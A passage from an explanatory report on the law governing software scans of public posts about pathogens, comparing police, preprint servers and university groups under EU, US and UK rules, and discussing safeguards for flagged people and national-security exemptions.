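Websites' terms of service can also restrict how their data is used. In 2016 the ACLU revealed that a company called Geofeedia had used data from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to help American police follow protests. All three platforms cut off its access. Facebook and Instagram announced in 2017 that developers could not use their data to build surveillance tools, and Twitter had similar rules.

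A site's terms of service are a contract, so a company that breaks them can lose its access or be sued, but breaking them is not usually a crime. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a data-collection company, from copying public pages while logged out. A police officer who reads a forum in an ordinary browser may not be breaking any terms, and a small science forum probably has no lawyers to enforce them.

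EU law gives researchers some protection from platforms' restrictions. Its copyright rules let research organisations mine texts they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying certain risks to society. Researchers relying on either law must still comply with the GDPR.

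### Three operators, one scan

Suppose a police agency, a preprint server and a university group all run the same model on texts about pathogens and store the scores with the authors' names.

| Operator | Main rules in the EU | Main rules in the US | Likely result of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police agency | Police directive, AI Act, human-rights convention | No warrant for public posts; the Privacy Act limits federal agencies' files | An inquiry that the author may never hear about |
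| Preprint server | GDPR, usually on the basis of legitimate interests | Mostly its own policies and its agreement with authors | A question, a delay or a refusal |
| University group | GDPR, with the research provisions | Few limits on using public data | None, if the group publishes only totals |

The preprint server has the simplest position. Authors already expect a check, the server can explain it before they submit, and the server needs the scores only until it decides whether to post a paper. Its position would be harder if it kept a permanent score for each author or shared flags with other servers or the police, because authors would not expect either.

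The university group's legal obligations depend most on where it works. In Europe, it needs a legal basis, a plan to protect the data and probably a formal assessment of the risks to the authors. In the United States, it might have to do very little, because federal ethics rules exempt much research on publicly available information. A US group that tracks how people in the EU behave online can also come under the GDPR, although a European regulator might struggle to enforce it abroad.

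In the United States, the police agency can lawfully do most of what the university group can, and its flags have much more serious consequences. The federal Privacy Act does not cover state or city forces. In Europe, the police directive narrows this difference, but it gives forces more freedom to keep a file secret than other organisations have.

### Safeguards for people whom software flags

Courts and regulators have required several protections that a biological monitoring system could adopt. Under *Rotaru*, a published law must specify what officials may collect, about whom, and for how long. The Canadian findings add a check on every supplier and a public list of sources. The commissioner thought such a list would reveal little about police methods, because the sources were supposedly open.

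Deleting cleared records would help the most people, because real cases are so rare that nearly everybody on file would be there by mistake. If reviewers had erased each record as soon as they cleared it, the student's file would have lasted a few days instead of five years. The judges in the Swedish case asked for a reason to retain each entry because an agency could otherwise justify keeping everything by arguing that a harmless post might look different next to a later one.

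The GDPR also requires an organisation that corrects or erases data to tell everyone who received them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Without this rule, the agency that created the student's file might delete it while a visa office kept its copy.

These protections work only if some body can enforce them. In the Swedish case, the judges found that the applicants had no effective remedy because the authorities supervising the security police could not order the police to destroy a file. The judges also accepted that the police could refuse the applicants full access to the information they held. A flagged person may therefore have to rely on an inspector who can read the whole file, and that inspector needs the power to have it deleted.

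### Exemptions for security agencies

Any system that looked for secret weapons programmes would most likely be run by intelligence services, which the strictest European rules do not bind. The GDPR and the police directive do not cover national security, which EU treaties reserve to member states. The AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so its ban on predicting crime from profiles would not apply unless the police used the same system for ordinary crime.

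In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice limited the national-security exemption by ruling that EU law applies when a government makes telephone and internet companies retain data for national security. The ruling does not cover data that a security service collects itself, without imposing duties on those companies. This includes copying public posts, which is limited mainly by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

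In the United States, a long-standing executive order lets intelligence agencies collect publicly available information about Americans. Agencies cannot exempt themselves from the Privacy Act's limits on keeping records of First Amendment activity, but courts have read the law-enforcement exception to those limits broadly enough to cover some national-security work.

Critics argue that this gives the least protection to the people who need it most, since a security flag can cost someone a visa or a career and they may never learn why. Defenders reply that telling people about a flag would warn the few who really are making a weapon. They add that parliamentary committees, special courts and inspectors with security clearance can check information that the public cannot see.

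British intelligence services need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep large sets of personal data on people who are mostly of no interest to them. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. One factor in judging that expectation is how far people have made the data public themselves, so a collection of forum posts would be an obvious candidate for the lighter procedure.

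The human-rights convention has no blanket exemption for security services, and both Rotaru and the Swedish applicants won cases over files that security services held on them. But they could sue only because they had found out about the files. Rotaru learned of his when officials produced a letter about it in another court case, and the Swedes could ask to see theirs only after Sweden relaxed its secrecy law in 1999. The student would also have to be lucky enough to find out about a file before suing.
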